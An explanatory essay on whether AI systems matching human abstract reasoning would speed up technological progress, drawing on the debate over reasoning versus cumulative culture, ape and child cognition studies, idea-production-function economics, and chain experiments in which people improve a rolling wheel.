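# Could a second entity with human-like abstract reasoning accelerate progress, and what would limit it?

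## The argument and the terms it uses

As far as anyone knows, only humans have built advanced technology. Other animals use tools, and some pass on simple traditions, but none has produced vaccines or computers. One explanation is that people can reason abstractly, which means they can work out what follows from general ideas and apply it where they have no experience. Another is that people have learned from one another for so many generations that their tools and methods are now beyond what any one person could invent. Companies are now building artificial intelligence (AI) systems that reason about mathematics, software and science. If abstract reasoning is what set humans apart, a second entity that can do it might make technology advance faster than humans have alone.

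In its simplest form the argument runs:

1. Abstract reasoning let humans build technology.
2. A digital system could match humans at abstract reasoning.
3. Therefore such a system would speed up technological progress.

A person can accept both premises and still doubt the conclusion. The first premise is about how technology arose, while the conclusion is about what more reasoning would do today. Reasoning may have been essential to early toolmakers without being what limits a modern laboratory, where work can stall because an experiment takes two years or a machine costs too much.

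*Abstract reasoning* here means working out what follows from general concepts and relations, including in new situations. *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (Henrich, 2023) gives the example of someone who sees a house sparrow for the first time and infers that it has hollow bones because it is a bird. *Social learning* means learning from others by observing them, copying them or taking lessons from them, rather than finding out for oneself. For example, a child may learn to tie shoelaces by watching a parent. *Cumulative culture* is knowledge and techniques that people improve over generations until no individual could have invented them alone. A smartphone is an example, since nobody starting from nothing could devise its battery, screen, radio and software. The *knowledge base* is the stock of recorded and practised knowledge that a new reasoner can draw on. For someone learning to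 cook, it includes recipe books and their relatives' cooking habits.

Such habits can preserve knowledge that nobody has put into words. Henrich notes that traditional recipes in the Americas call for wood ash in corn meal. The ash is alkaline and releases niacin, a vitamin that prevents the disease pellagra. Yet the cooks researchers interviewed said the ash was just a custom and thought it unnecessary. A clever newcomer who reasoned that the ash was pointless and left it out would have risked pellagra.

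### Did reasoning or shared knowledge do the work?

The psychologist Steven Pinker makes the case for reasoning in *The Cognitive Niche* (2010). Almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism, which has evolved some defence such as speed, armour or poison. Other species evolve ways around these defences over many generations. Humans devise them within a lifetime, by working through causes and effects in their heads, and the prey cannot evolve fast enough to keep up. Pinker gives the example of the Yanomamö of South America, who smoke armadillos out of long burrows. After the hunters had dug several holes without finding the animal, one of them knotted the end of a vine, pushed it down the burrow and twirled it while companions listened at the ground for the noise. They dug there and found the armadillo.

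Pinker offers a second hypothesis to explain how minds that evolved for tasks like hunting can do physics. He suggests that people reuse their concepts of objects, forces and places as metaphors for abstract subjects, and combine them freely. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that if humans do science with an ability that evolved for survival, AI systems that developers optimise for research could become much better at it. The "intelligence explosion" of the title is a rapid rise in AI capability caused by AI improving AI.

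Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) replied to Pinker in *The cultural niche*. They argue that humans may be smarter than other animals, but nobody is smart enough to work out alone how to live in even one habitat. Their evidence includes two Arctic expeditions. Sir John Franklin's ships became stuck in the ice at King William Island in 1846. His crews had an extensive library, a three-year supply of food, and the same native intelligence as the Netsilik Inuit, who had lived in the area for almost a thousand years. The crews had two years to work out how to live there, but they all died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island from 1903. He sought out the Netsilik, learned from them how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and went on to make the first successful traverse of the Northwest Passage.

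The fate of Franklin's crew is good evidence that a group of capable adults cannot reason their way to an inherited body of knowledge in a couple of years. It is much weaker evidence about how the Netsilik came to have that knowledge. Somebody first thought of each part of the seal harpoon, perhaps by the kind of reasoning Pinker describes and perhaps by a lucky accident, and we cannot tell which from the crew's fate. Boyd and colleagues accept that people probably surpass chimpanzees at planning and causal reasoning, but deny that this is enough to explain human success. Pinker grants that the armadillo hunters got some of their skill from earlier generations. So they disagree about how much reasoning and social learning each contributed, and the two may not be separable. Henrich reports a hypothesis by Zeng and colleagues that social learning itself made people better at abstraction, because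 other people's experience gave each learner far more examples to generalise from.

*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) applies the culture-first view to AI. Developers train large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, on an enormous amount of human writing. The paper concludes that what moves into silicon is "not abstract reasoning but social intelligence in externalized form".

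If the argument starts from shared knowledge instead of reasoning, its conclusion can still hold, but it becomes conditional. A digital system would speed up progress to the extent that it can use what people already know, add something new, and spread what it adds.

The premise that a digital system could match human reasoning is easier to accept in 2026 than it was a few years ago. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI might develop beyond human level, lists recent AI achievements that include a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and faster algorithms for multiplying matrices, or grids of numbers. According to the study, the system that produced the algorithms reached solutions beyond its training data. The study also describes a possible "abstraction barrier", meaning that systems that learn mainly from human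 writing may be confined to human concepts. Genewein and colleagues think that a modern model trained on as much text as today, but with only the science that existed before Newton, would be highly unlikely to arrive at general relativity. They may well be right, but no single person with the same library would have got there either, and it took a great many people more than two centuries. The thought experiment therefore supports the culture-first account of human progress at least as much as it counts against digital reasoning.

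### One more mind, or a second population

"A second entity" could mean one additional mind. Hundreds of thousands of babies are born every day, and nobody expects any particular one to change the pace of technology. A digital system that equalled one person and ran as a single copy at human speed would matter about as much as one more person. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that there are roughly ten million working researchers, so adding one of ordinary ability would increase the total by one part in ten million.

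An extraordinary mind might count for more. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention Einstein and the mathematician Ramanujan, who far outshone others with similar calculating ability. Henrich is sceptical about lone genius because several people have often made the same discovery at about the same time, as happened with calculus, the telephone and natural selection. What these discoveries built on was already available. If that pattern is general, even a brilliant new mind would mostly bring discoveries forward by some years.

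The phrase could also mean a second population, and this reading is more natural for software. Operators can copy a digital system exactly, including everything it has learned, and can pause it or run it faster on better hardware. Training more human researchers takes years, but Genewein and colleagues estimate that running about twenty times as many artificial researchers would take hours if a company diverted computers from other work, or weeks if it had to install new machines. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine starting with the equivalent of a hundred thousand expert researchers, whose combined effort doubles repeatedly until it exceeds that of all human researchers and later that of all living people. This projection depends on the supply of computing power and on continued improvements in software.

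The difference between the two readings is especially large under the culture-first account. A lone digital reasoner is in Franklin's position, or in Amundsen's if it has good access to what others know. A population can be what Henrich and Muthukrishna call a *collective brain*, whose members exchange and recombine ideas. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that the culture of advanced AI systems would eventually evolve much faster than human culture, because digital systems can share what they know at far higher bandwidth than speech and writing allow. Copies of one system may have little to teach each other, though. Human groups gain from their members' different skills, and Genewein and colleagues treat it as an open question how far a group of near-identical models can gain in the same way.

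### An equation for the pace of progress

Economists describe the growth of technology with an *idea production function*, an equation that relates it to research effort and to the technology already achieved. MacAskill and Moorhouse use this form:

growth of A = α · S^λ · A^(−β)

- A is the level of technology, and its growth is the proportional improvement per year.
- S is research effort: the combined input of thinking, computing power, equipment and experiments.
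- λ (lambda), the parallel exponent, sets how much extra effort counts when many work at once.
- β (beta), the difficulty exponent, sets how quickly further progress becomes harder as technology advances.
- α (alpha) is a constant that fixes the scale.

The economist Charles Jones derives long-run growth from an equation of this kind. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), he interprets λ as an allowance for duplication. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. If λ were one half, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling the effort would raise the rate by about 41%, and doubling the rate would take four times the effort.

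The effect of a "second entity" depends on whether it means one more researcher or a second population as large as the existing one. If ten million researchers are already at work and λ is no greater than 1, one more raises the growth of A by at most one part in ten million. A second population with matching laboratories and computers multiplies growth by 2^λ. If all research, including experiments, ran twice as fast, progress would double whatever the value of λ.

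How long would the gain last? Suppose research effort doubles once and then grows at its old rate. Progress jumps, but a higher A makes each further improvement harder, and growth drifts back to where it was. Technology ends up permanently ahead, by a factor of 2^(λ/β), without advancing permanently faster. For growth to hold steady, S^λ has to rise exactly as fast as A^β, which gives:

long-run growth of A = (λ/β) · growth of S

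Lasting acceleration therefore requires research effort to keep growing faster than before. Jones points out that growth in human research effort ultimately depends on population growth. A digital population can grow as fast as its owners can add computing power or make the software more efficient.

Limits on computing power and experiments affect S. MacAskill and Moorhouse split research effort into cognitive labour, C, and physical labour and equipment, P, and combine them as S = C^γ · P^(1−γ), where γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. If P stays fixed, doubling C multiplies S by only 2^γ, which is less than double. S can still grow without limit, because in this formula enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. Whether that is realistic depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is below 1, a fixed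 supply of equipment limits S, however many digital minds are thinking. A shortage of computing power can limit AI research in two ways, since the research needs it both to run the digital researchers and to carry out their experiments.

Communication affects progress through λ. Researchers who do not know what others are doing repeat their work, which lowers λ, and good communication should raise it. Jones allows λ to take any positive value. If λ is above 1, people working in parallel help each other more than they get in each other's way, which is roughly what we would expect of a well-connected group if the idea of a collective brain is right.

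β represents the net effect of past discoveries on the difficulty of new ones. Discovery gets harder because researchers tend to find the easy things first, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call "fishing out", but existing knowledge also helps because each discovery builds on earlier ones. Jones shows the net effect by rewriting the equation to give the absolute amount of new technology per year, which is proportional to S^λ · A^(1−β). If β is below 1, past discoveries make researchers more productive in absolute terms, though proportional growth still gets harder to sustain. If β is above 1, the easy discoveries run out faster than accumulated knowledge can compensate.

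Another limitation of the equation is that it adds up researchers of every ability into a single S, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) finds it implausible that enough first-year computer-science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli instead models separately which research tasks an AI system can do at all and how much it gets done per unit of computing power. In this model, if a system cannot do an essential task, humans still have to do it, even if a million copies of the system are running.

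The equation also leaves out access to knowledge. A enters it as if every researcher could use all of it. Jones has a good reason for this, since any number of people can use an idea at once, such as the code of a spreadsheet program, which is not true of a machine. But somebody still has to pass the idea on. Franklin's crew starved on an island where the knowledge that would have saved them existed. Similarly, a system that learns mainly from text would lack whatever people know how to do but have never written down.

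## Humans and chimpanzees: what made the difference

The last common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees lived about six million years ago. Human brains are now about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, and Henrich dates their rapid growth to the last two million years. Technology took off much later. People with brains about as large as ours lived in Africa by about 300,000 years ago, but farming is only about 12,000 years old and the steam engine about 300. Everyone lived by hunting and gathering for roughly 95% of the time that brains of modern size have existed.

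This delay counts against the idea that a large brain is enough by itself, or that social learning is, because those early people could presumably learn from one another too. Perhaps knowledge had to build up slowly before it could support fast change, or perhaps minds kept changing after brains had reached their present size. Laland and Seed (2021) suggest in their review, *Understanding Human Cognitive Uniqueness*, that humans would have looked less special even 50,000 years ago. Nobody can test people from that time, so researchers compare living humans with living apes.

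### Toddlers and apes on the same tests

If humans simply have more intelligence of a general kind, children should beat apes by a similar margin on every sort of task. If humans instead evolved special skills for learning from others, young children should be ahead on social tasks and about level on the rest. Herrmann, Call and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, tested these predictions with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. The children had been talking for about a year and were still years away from school. Every child and ape did the same 16 tasks, ten about the physical world and six about other individuals. These are some of the scores:

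| Share of correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using noise to locate a hidden reward | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| Reaching a reward with a stick | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Solving a problem after a demonstration | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Gesturing to get a hidden reward | 72% | 74% | 73% |

The overall averages fit the idea of special social skills better than the individual tasks do. On three of the four tasks about causes, the children averaged 80% and the chimpanzees 63%, and the children led on each. They lost that lead on the fourth, a single attempt to rake in a reward with a stick. The social average also depends heavily on one task. Learning from a demonstration took only three trials but makes up a third of the social score, and without it the children's lead falls from 38 percentage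 points to 20. Guessing may also have narrowed the physical gap, since a child or ape could succeed by luck on 90% of the physical tasks but only a third of the social ones.

The results on causes led Herrmann and colleagues to offer a second interpretation. Humans may be unusually good at understanding hidden causes in general, and other people's thoughts are one kind of hidden cause. Something close to abstract reasoning would then again be central to the difference between humans and chimpanzees. They suspect that the skill evolved first for understanding people and only later extended to objects, although their scores cannot confirm the order.

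A two-year-old's reasoning is also far from fully developed. Herrmann and colleagues think that early social skills let children absorb the language, number systems and methods that adults reason with. This is plausible, but they tested children before most of that learning had happened, so we cannot tell from these scores how much of the adult advantage comes from what children learn later.

### Building on a solution

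Cumulative culture requires learners to pick up skills and then build on them. Dean, Kendal and colleagues (2012) tested this with a puzzle box in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*. Sliding a door gave a small reward. Pressing a button let the door slide further, to a better reward, and turning a dial let it slide further still, to the best one. The rewards were carrot, apple and then grapes for chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys, and increasingly attractive stickers for children.

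Of 35 children aged three and four, 15 reached the last of the task's three stages within two and a half hours. Of 33 chimpanzees, one reached it in 30 hours and four more reached the second stage. No capuchin reached the last stage in 53 hours. Seeing a trained companion who could do all three stages did not help the chimpanzees much.

The children worked on the box together. Dean and colleagues counted 23 cases in which one child instructed another, for example by saying "push that button there", and 215 in which a child gave a reward away. The apes and monkeys did neither. Children got further if they received more instruction (a correlation of 0.60), received more gifts (0.54) or copied others more (0.41). All 15 children who reached the last stage had at least one of these kinds of support, while seven of the eight who solved nothing had none. Theft of rewards, bullying by dominant animals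 and satisfaction with the first reward did not explain the failures of the apes and monkeys.

Dean and colleagues conclude that teaching, imitation and generosity made the difference. But once one child in a group has solved the last stage, the others have more to copy and more rewards to receive, so help and success would rise together even if much of the help was unnecessary. In each of the five groups that solved it, the first child to turn the dial had nobody to copy. Some of the same researchers later ran the comparison missing from this study, testing children with and without social support. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* reports that children could reach the last stage without it. Children may therefore outperform apes partly because they are better at solving the box by themselves.

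### Learning what they could not invent

Some researchers go further and argue that apes never copy know-how. On this view, each ape reinvents a behaviour already within its reach, and its companions only draw its attention to the right place or object. Two teams published evidence on this question on the same day in March 2024.

van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, worked with 66 chimpanzees in two groups at a sanctuary in Zambia. They installed a box that worked like a vending machine. A chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer and hold it open, put the ball in, and push the drawer back to get peanuts. In three months, with about 75 balls lying nearby, no chimpanzee managed it. The researchers then trained one female in each group and let the others watch her over 39 two-hour sessions.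 Of the other 64 chimpanzees, 14 learned to work the box.

All 14 chimpanzees that learned the skill had watched a successful attempt at least nine times, and its spread followed who had watched whom. One chimpanzee learned after nine observations, while another saw 406 and never succeeded. Van Leeuwen and colleagues lost recordings of hundreds of early attempts in a theft, so the evidence that the animals tried hard during the first three months rests partly on the researchers' memories. Even so, it is hard to believe that 14 chimpanzees independently invented the skill just after a demonstrator arrived.

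Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, found something similar in an animal with a far smaller brain. To open a box and reach sugar water, the bees had to push a blue tab aside before pushing a red one. Three colonies without a demonstrator had 36 to 72 hours with the boxes and never opened one. Even the demonstrators learned to push the blue tab only after the researchers put a temporary reward under it. Yet 5 of 15 untrained bees learned the whole sequence from a trained partner in at most 13 hours together.

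How the bees learned helps explain the result. Some demonstrators pushed the two tabs separately, and none of their five partners learned. Others squeezed past both tabs in one movement, and five of their ten partners learned. Bridges and colleagues think that a bee following close behind ended up making the same movement without needing to imitate or understand it.

So some other animals can also learn from others what they failed to invent. But in both experiments humans supplied the invention, and neither team tested whether the animals would improve it. A species needs new ideas and a way of keeping them, and chimpanzees seem to be short of both. The researcher Victoria Horner, commenting on the three-stage box in Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don't*, noted that chimpanzees take longer to invent a behaviour and need more opportunities to pass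 it on. She thought cumulative culture might be extremely rare in other species, rather than totally absent.

### Rival explanations

Henrich argues that a change in the environment, rather than a special mutation, started human ancestors on cumulative culture well over a million years ago. After that, individuals who learned well from others did best, and evolution favoured larger brains for storing what others knew. He supports this with a tropical counterpart to Franklin's expedition. In 1854, 27 Americans led by Lieutenant Isaac Strain tried to cross the forests of Panama without local guides. They broke their fishhook, could not make the canoes and traps that the local Cuna people used, and poisoned themselves with plants and a toad. Six died before a British party with Cuna guides rescued the rest.

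Humans had foraged for about two million years, much of that time in the tropics, so Panama is a fairer test of unaided intelligence than the Arctic. But as with Franklin's crew, the men's failure is weak evidence about how the local knowledge first arose. People could have come to depend on that knowledge after it arose, just as people who have cooked for generations can no longer live well on raw food.

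Pinker gives priority to reasoning in his account of the "cognitive niche", while Boyd, Richerson and Henrich give it to shared knowledge in their account of the "cultural niche". Both sides expect humans to be clever and to learn from one another, so the animal experiments do not show which ability made the other worth having.

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* that human brains store more information and pass more of it between their parts in a given time. They think it is a mistake to look for one special skill, social or otherwise. In one test of simple learning, an animal has to tip over the odd one out of three objects to get food. Cats and raccoons were still at chance after 4,800 trials. Monkeys needed about 3,500 trials to reach 90% accuracy and chimpanzees about 2,200. Children aged three to five needed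 about 200, and six-year-olds about 100.

Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that a difference of degree could produce language or mathematics because a mind that holds too few items cannot detect some patterns at all. Someone who can remember only three letters cannot notice that ABAB repeats. An analogy such as "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar" also requires holding four things in mind at once. They see a parallel in machine learning, where some neural networks do no better than a beginner at a task until they have billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a network has learned.

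This theory seems to conflict with the finding that toddlers and chimpanzees did equally well on physical tasks. But Cantlon and Piantadosi think that children start to outperform apes at around three, just after the age that Herrmann and colleagues tested. They also think that apes and monkeys can learn short sequences from others, but that the three-stage box required one too long for them. On that view, limited memory would make an animal look like a poor social learner.

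Nobody has a direct measure of this capacity that works across species. Trial counts also depend on motivation and on how well the animal or child understands what the experimenter wants, and Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that verbal instruction helps children. Until someone can measure capacity separately, researchers risk inferring it from the same performance it is meant to explain.

Laland and Seed reviewed planning, tool use, problem solving, social understanding and communication. They found no trait unique to humans that could explain human success on its own. Chimpanzees use about 20 types of tool. A crow has bent a wire into a hook to get food, which most children cannot work out alone until they are eight or nine. Humans stand out because they are good at so many things, and Laland and Seed argue that these abilities strengthen each other as a child grows up. Language, for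 example, helps a child combine ideas about objects and actions, which makes the child better with tools.

Human brains have a long time to do this. In the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and self-control, the genes that help nerve cells connect are most active about five years after birth, compared with a few months in chimpanzees. I find the account convincing as a description of childhood, but it doesn't explain why the feedback became so strong in one species.

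### The Cultural Brain Hypothesis

Muthukrishna, Doebeli, Chudek and Henrich (2018) built a computer simulation of how such a feedback could start, in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*. Their hypothesis is that brains grew because they store and manage useful information, whatever its source. Each simulated individual inherits a brain size and a tendency to learn either alone or from others. Every generation then goes through four steps:

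1. Birth: individuals have offspring, who inherit these traits with small random changes.
2. Learning: the young acquire useful knowledge by finding things out or by copying others. A larger brain can hold more of it.
3. Migration: some individuals move between groups and take their knowledge with them.
4. Selection: a larger brain makes death more likely, because brains are costly to grow and feed, while useful knowledge makes death less likely.

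Suppose one individual is born with a slightly larger brain than the rest of its group. If the group knows very little, the extra capacity stays mostly empty, and the individual has the disadvantages of a larger brain without the benefits. If the group knows a lot, the individual can fill that capacity by copying others, which improves its chances of surviving and having large-brained offspring. Those offspring can hold more knowledge, so the next generation has more to copy, and the benefits of a still larger brain come to outweigh its disadvantages. Better knowledge also allows larger groups to survive, which gives each learner more individuals to learn from.

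The process runs away only under narrow conditions. Individuals have to copy accurately, knowledge has to be very useful in their environment, and a few individuals must not have most of the offspring. Even in this culture-first model, individuals also have to be fairly good at finding things out for themselves, or there will be nothing worth copying to get the process started.

Among primates, the species that learn most from others tend to have larger brains, as the simulation predicts. However, Laland and Seed report that the more inventive species have larger brains too. A simulation can show that learning from others could have led to large brains, but not that it did so in our ancestors. Brain size in the model stands for everything that helps an individual hold knowledge, so the results cannot show whether memory or reasoning drove the growth.

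### How accurate does copying have to be?

Accuracy matters so much because a mistake can end a tradition. Lewis and Laland (2012) studied this in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*. Imagine that an inventor teaches a skill to one person, who teaches it to another, and so on, until somebody gets it wrong. If each learner copies correctly with probability p, the expected number of people who ever have the skill, including the inventor, is:

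1 + p + p² + p³ + … = 1/(1 − p)

The chain lasts for 10 people on average at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95%, and 100 at 99%. Raising accuracy by only five percentage points, from 90% to 95%, halves the rate of mistakes and so doubles the time in which somebody might improve the skill.

Suppose that one in 15 people who have the skill finds an improvement. A chain of 10 then produces about 0.7 improvements on average before it breaks, and a chain of 20 produces about 1.3. If copying stayed at 90%, people would have to find improvements twice as often to match the longer chain. In Lewis and Laland's own simulations, which also allowed individuals to invent, modify and combine skills, small gains in copying accuracy mattered more than extra invention.

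Reasoning still matters, because it can make copying more accurate. A learner who understands why a joint has to be tight can put back a step that the teacher forgot to show. But people can also copy accurately without understanding. Laland and Seed describe experiments in which children, unlike chimpanzees, copied pointless actions such as tapping a box before raking out a reward. Such copying wastes time with a simple box, but in a recipe like the one with corn meal and wood ash, it preserves a step whose purpose nobody knows.

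### Why the causes are hard to separate

Researchers have come closest to varying mind and upbringing independently by raising apes among humans. Cantlon and Piantadosi describe a project that gave a child and a bonobo, a close relative of the chimpanzee, similar language training from the age of three months, using a keyboard of symbols. Over nine months of testing at around age two, the child's average utterance grew from 1.9 to 3.2 units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. According to Laland and Seed, apes that grow up with people do better on tests than other apes but remain far behind humans. Access to human culture is therefore not enough without a human brain. Nor was a human brain enough for the men who starved in Panama and the Arctic, because they lacked the local culture.

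Reasoning and social learning are both necessary, but that does not tell us how much each contributed. Better reasoning makes other people's knowledge more useful, and better social learning gives reasoning more to work with. Because each multiplies the effect of the other, there may be no correct answer to what percentage of human success came from each. They may also be partly the same ability. Henrich cites evidence that children readily work out how a tool functions when they are learning from another person, but not when they see the same events without one.

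The argument about a second reasoner depends on the narrower question of whether more reasoning would speed up a population that already shares its knowledge. Comparisons between species are poorly suited to answering this because humans and chimpanzees differ in reasoning, memory and social learning all at once. Experiments on groups of people avoid this problem because every participant has a human brain and researchers can change what participants pass on to each other.

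## The wheel experiments: improving a device without understanding it

Three research teams have given groups of people the same engineering problem. A wheel with four spokes sits at the top of two sloping rails. Each spoke carries a weight that can be set at any of 12 positions between the hub and the tip. Participants place the weights to make the wheel cover about a metre of track as fast as possible. They work in chains of five, with each person representing one generation. Each person has five tries, and everyone except the first begins by seeing two of the previous person's tries and their results. Maxime Derex and three colleagues published the first version, from Lille, in 2019. Teams in Lyon and Gothenburg later repeated it with changes. *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment* (Högberg, Lombard and colleagues, 2024) compares all three.

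The wheel's behaviour is hard to guess, but it depends on only two things. CNRS, the French national research organisation, describes them as the way the mass is spread around the axle and the position of the centre of mass. The first is the *moment of inertia*, which measures how hard it is to set the wheel spinning. Four weights of mass m, at distances r₁ to r₄ from the axle, contribute roughly:

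m · (r₁² + r₂² + r₃² + r₄²)

In Lille the innermost position was 6.5 cm from the centre and the outermost about 37 cm. Because the formula squares the distance, sliding a weight all the way out multiplied its contribution by about 33. A wheel with its weights near the hub therefore picks up speed more easily.

The *centre of mass* is the point at which the wheel would balance. If all four weights are equally far out, it lies on the axle and doesn't turn the wheel. If the top weight is farther out than the others, the centre of mass starts high and turns the wheel as it falls. But moving a weight outward also raises the moment of inertia, so the best designs keep most of the weight near the hub, with the top weight somewhat farther out.

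### Faster wheels, same test scores

The Lille team recruited 140 people from French universities. Half of them worked in 14 chains, in which each person saw only the previous person's last two arrangements and the speeds they reached. Each person had five tries. The average speed on the final try rose from 123.6 metres per hour in the first generation to 145.7 in the fifth. The maximum possible was about 154. After their five tries, each person predicted which wheel would be faster in each of ten pairs. The first generation averaged 4.6 correct answers and the fifth 4.5.

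The other 14 chains could also pass on a written theory of up to 340 characters, but their wheels improved no faster. Of the 56 people who inherited a theory, only six got one that covered both factors, 32 got one that covered a single factor, and 18 got one that was no use. People who inherited a theory about one factor understood that factor better and the other one worse. Someone who believes that only the moment of inertia matters will mostly build balanced wheels, and can't learn from them what an off-centre weight can do.

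Robert Boyd, a member of the Lille team, had argued against Pinker that people do not need to understand a technology to improve it. The result supports that view, but the statistical uncertainty in the test scores is large enough to allow a gain in understanding of a quarter of a point per generation, or about one point out of ten over the whole chain. The experiment can therefore rule out a large rise in understanding but not a modest one.

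### Does a quiz measure understanding?

The Lyon team expected the opposite result. Its members defend the *technical-reasoning hypothesis* that people improve tools by reasoning about what physically makes them work, and need this reasoning even to learn a technique from someone else.

The team's paper, *Technical reasoning is important to avoid reinventing the wheel*, points out that the Lille quiz had a third answer, "no difference", which was never correct. People who expected the three answers to be correct equally often might choose it a third of the time and lose those points. This habit would lower scores in every generation, so it could not by itself hide a large improvement. But it would shrink any improvement by about a third, and a small rise is easy to miss with ten questions and 14 people per generation.

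In *Technical reasoning is important for cumulative technological culture* (2021), Osiurak, Lasserre and colleagues rebuilt the wheel and again used chains of five. They wrote two new tests of 24 questions, without the "no difference" answer, and added a control group that never used the wheel. This time understanding rose along with speed. According to Högberg and colleagues, the Lyon results also showed that people who worked on the wheel with no help from others came to understand it better.

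This makes it hard to argue that understanding doesn't grow as a device improves, but it does not show that understanding caused the improvement. Understanding could be a by-product of success, because a person who inherits a fast wheel and varies it has better material to learn from than someone who starts with a slow one.

The Gothenburg team tested 90 students and staff in 18 chains of five, with six chains in each of three conditions. Everyone left a written theory for the next person in the chain. In the first condition, people also passed on their last two arrangements, as in Lille. The second was the same, except that an experimenter twice asked people to explain their reasoning. In the third, people passed on their two best arrangements instead of their last two. Wheels improved in all three conditions and came close to the maximum speed by the fourth generation. Neither explaining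 the reasoning nor passing on the best arrangements made a clear difference.

Scores on the ten-pair quiz rose only slightly and were unrelated to how fast people's wheels were. The written theories improved by about 0.4 points per generation over the first four generations, on a scale from 0 to 4, and people with better theories tended to build faster wheels. Högberg and colleagues conclude that the quiz is a poor test, because people practise building wheels and then have to compare pictures of them.

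Their own measure has a different weakness. Participants read their predecessor's theory before writing their own, so they could score well by repeating a good sentence from it. They could also write that the fast wheel they had inherited had its weights near the hub, without knowing why that helped. These shortcuts are less useful on a quiz about unfamiliar wheels. The two measures probably give different results because predicting how a new wheel will perform takes a different skill from describing one that worked.

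People do mix social learning with technical or causal reasoning. One participant wrote that the wheel goes faster "when it gains momentum early on", which draws on ideas about motion from outside the experiment. Högberg and colleagues argue that the two abilities cannot be separated, but an experiment can separate them by preventing people from using one, even if they work together in ordinary life.

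### Watching someone make a tool

The wheel task makes copying unusually easy. To reproduce an earlier wheel, a participant only has to enter four numbers on a computer, and in Gothenburg many people did not at first notice the real wheel in front of them. Somebody copying a bow has to get the shape of the wood and the tension of the string right. *Bringing cumulative technological culture beyond copying versus reasoning* reviews research on tool use and concludes that people need causal understanding even to reproduce what another person does with a tool. If so, the wheel experiments leave out one of the main uses of reasoning, which is to help people copy.

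Brain imaging gives this idea some support. Bluet, Reynaud and colleagues (2025), in *The technical-reasoning network is recruited when people observe others make or teach*, scanned people while they watched videos of tool-making. In some videos the maker just worked, and in others the maker pointed out important parts as a teacher would. Both kinds activated an area in the left parietal lobe more than watching someone move objects around did. Earlier studies had linked this area to reasoning about tools and physical events. The teaching videos also activated a region on the right side of the brain that helps people recognise when somebody is trying to communicate.

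In a third kind of video, viewers saw only the tool at three stages of its making, so they had to infer the steps. The technical-reasoning areas did not respond more strongly than in the control videos. This result fits the hypothesis poorly, since working out how something was made seems to require more reasoning than watching someone make it. Bluet and colleagues suspect that seeing each stage for a few seconds, without handling the object, was not enough to prompt real reverse engineering. They also leave open whether activity in these areas is associated with better understanding. The scans are evidence that watching a toolmaker involves more than memorizing a sequence of movements, but they cannot show how much a viewer has understood.

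### Taking the causes away

Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning in the cultural evolution*, of technology, found a way to control how much reasoning could help. They recruited 900 people online for two experiments, with 30 chains of five in each condition, more than twice as many as in Lille or Lyon. The conditions were:

- **A wheel:** people set the weights on a simulated wheel and watched it roll.
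- **Sliders with a pattern:** people moved four sliders and knew nothing about a wheel, but each arrangement earned the same money as the matching wheel.
- **Sliders without a pattern:** a computer assigned the payments to arrangements at random, so the results of earlier tries gave no clue about untried ones.

Earnings rose over the generations in all three conditions. With random payments, there was nothing to understand, so people could only find a good arrangement by chance and pass it on. Their earnings still rose by about 1.3 pence per generation in the first experiment, where the best arrangement paid 40 pence. This is the strongest evidence from any version of the task that improvement does not require understanding.

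People who had a pattern to discover earned much more, but part of their lead was luck. Many participants began with symmetrical arrangements, and a symmetrical wheel always rolls. In the second experiment, Saral and colleagues removed the advantage of symmetry by making one weight heavier and asking for the slowest wheel that would still reach the end. The lead shrank from about 11 pence per try to about 4, and came mainly from the first three generations. After that, the better designs were close to ones that did not roll at all, and people's ideas about what worked were too rough to tell them apart.

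Knowing that the task was about a wheel gave no earnings advantage in either experiment. This counts against the claim that people need a special kind of reasoning about physical objects, at least for a problem like this one. But the people with sliders may have done little more than keep moving a slider in whichever direction raised earnings, which a simple computer program can do. An experiment that gives people five tries and no means of measuring or calculating may greatly understate what more thorough reasoning could add.

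### Would trial and error work on an engine?

Four weights with 12 positions each allow 12⁴ = 20,736 arrangements. A chain's 25 tries cover about 0.1% of them, but a chain can still do quite well by chance, because the best of 25 random arrangements will on average beat about 96% of all possible arrangements. This is true however many arrangements there are, so the number of possible arrangements doesn't explain why an engine is harder to improve than a wheel.

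The greater difficulty is that most arrangements of an engine's parts would not run at all. In the first experiment by Saral and colleagues, every balanced wheel rolled, and so did about a third of the unbalanced ones. If only one in a million arrangements of an engine's parts would run, twenty-five random tries would have about a 1 in 40,000 chance of producing a working engine.

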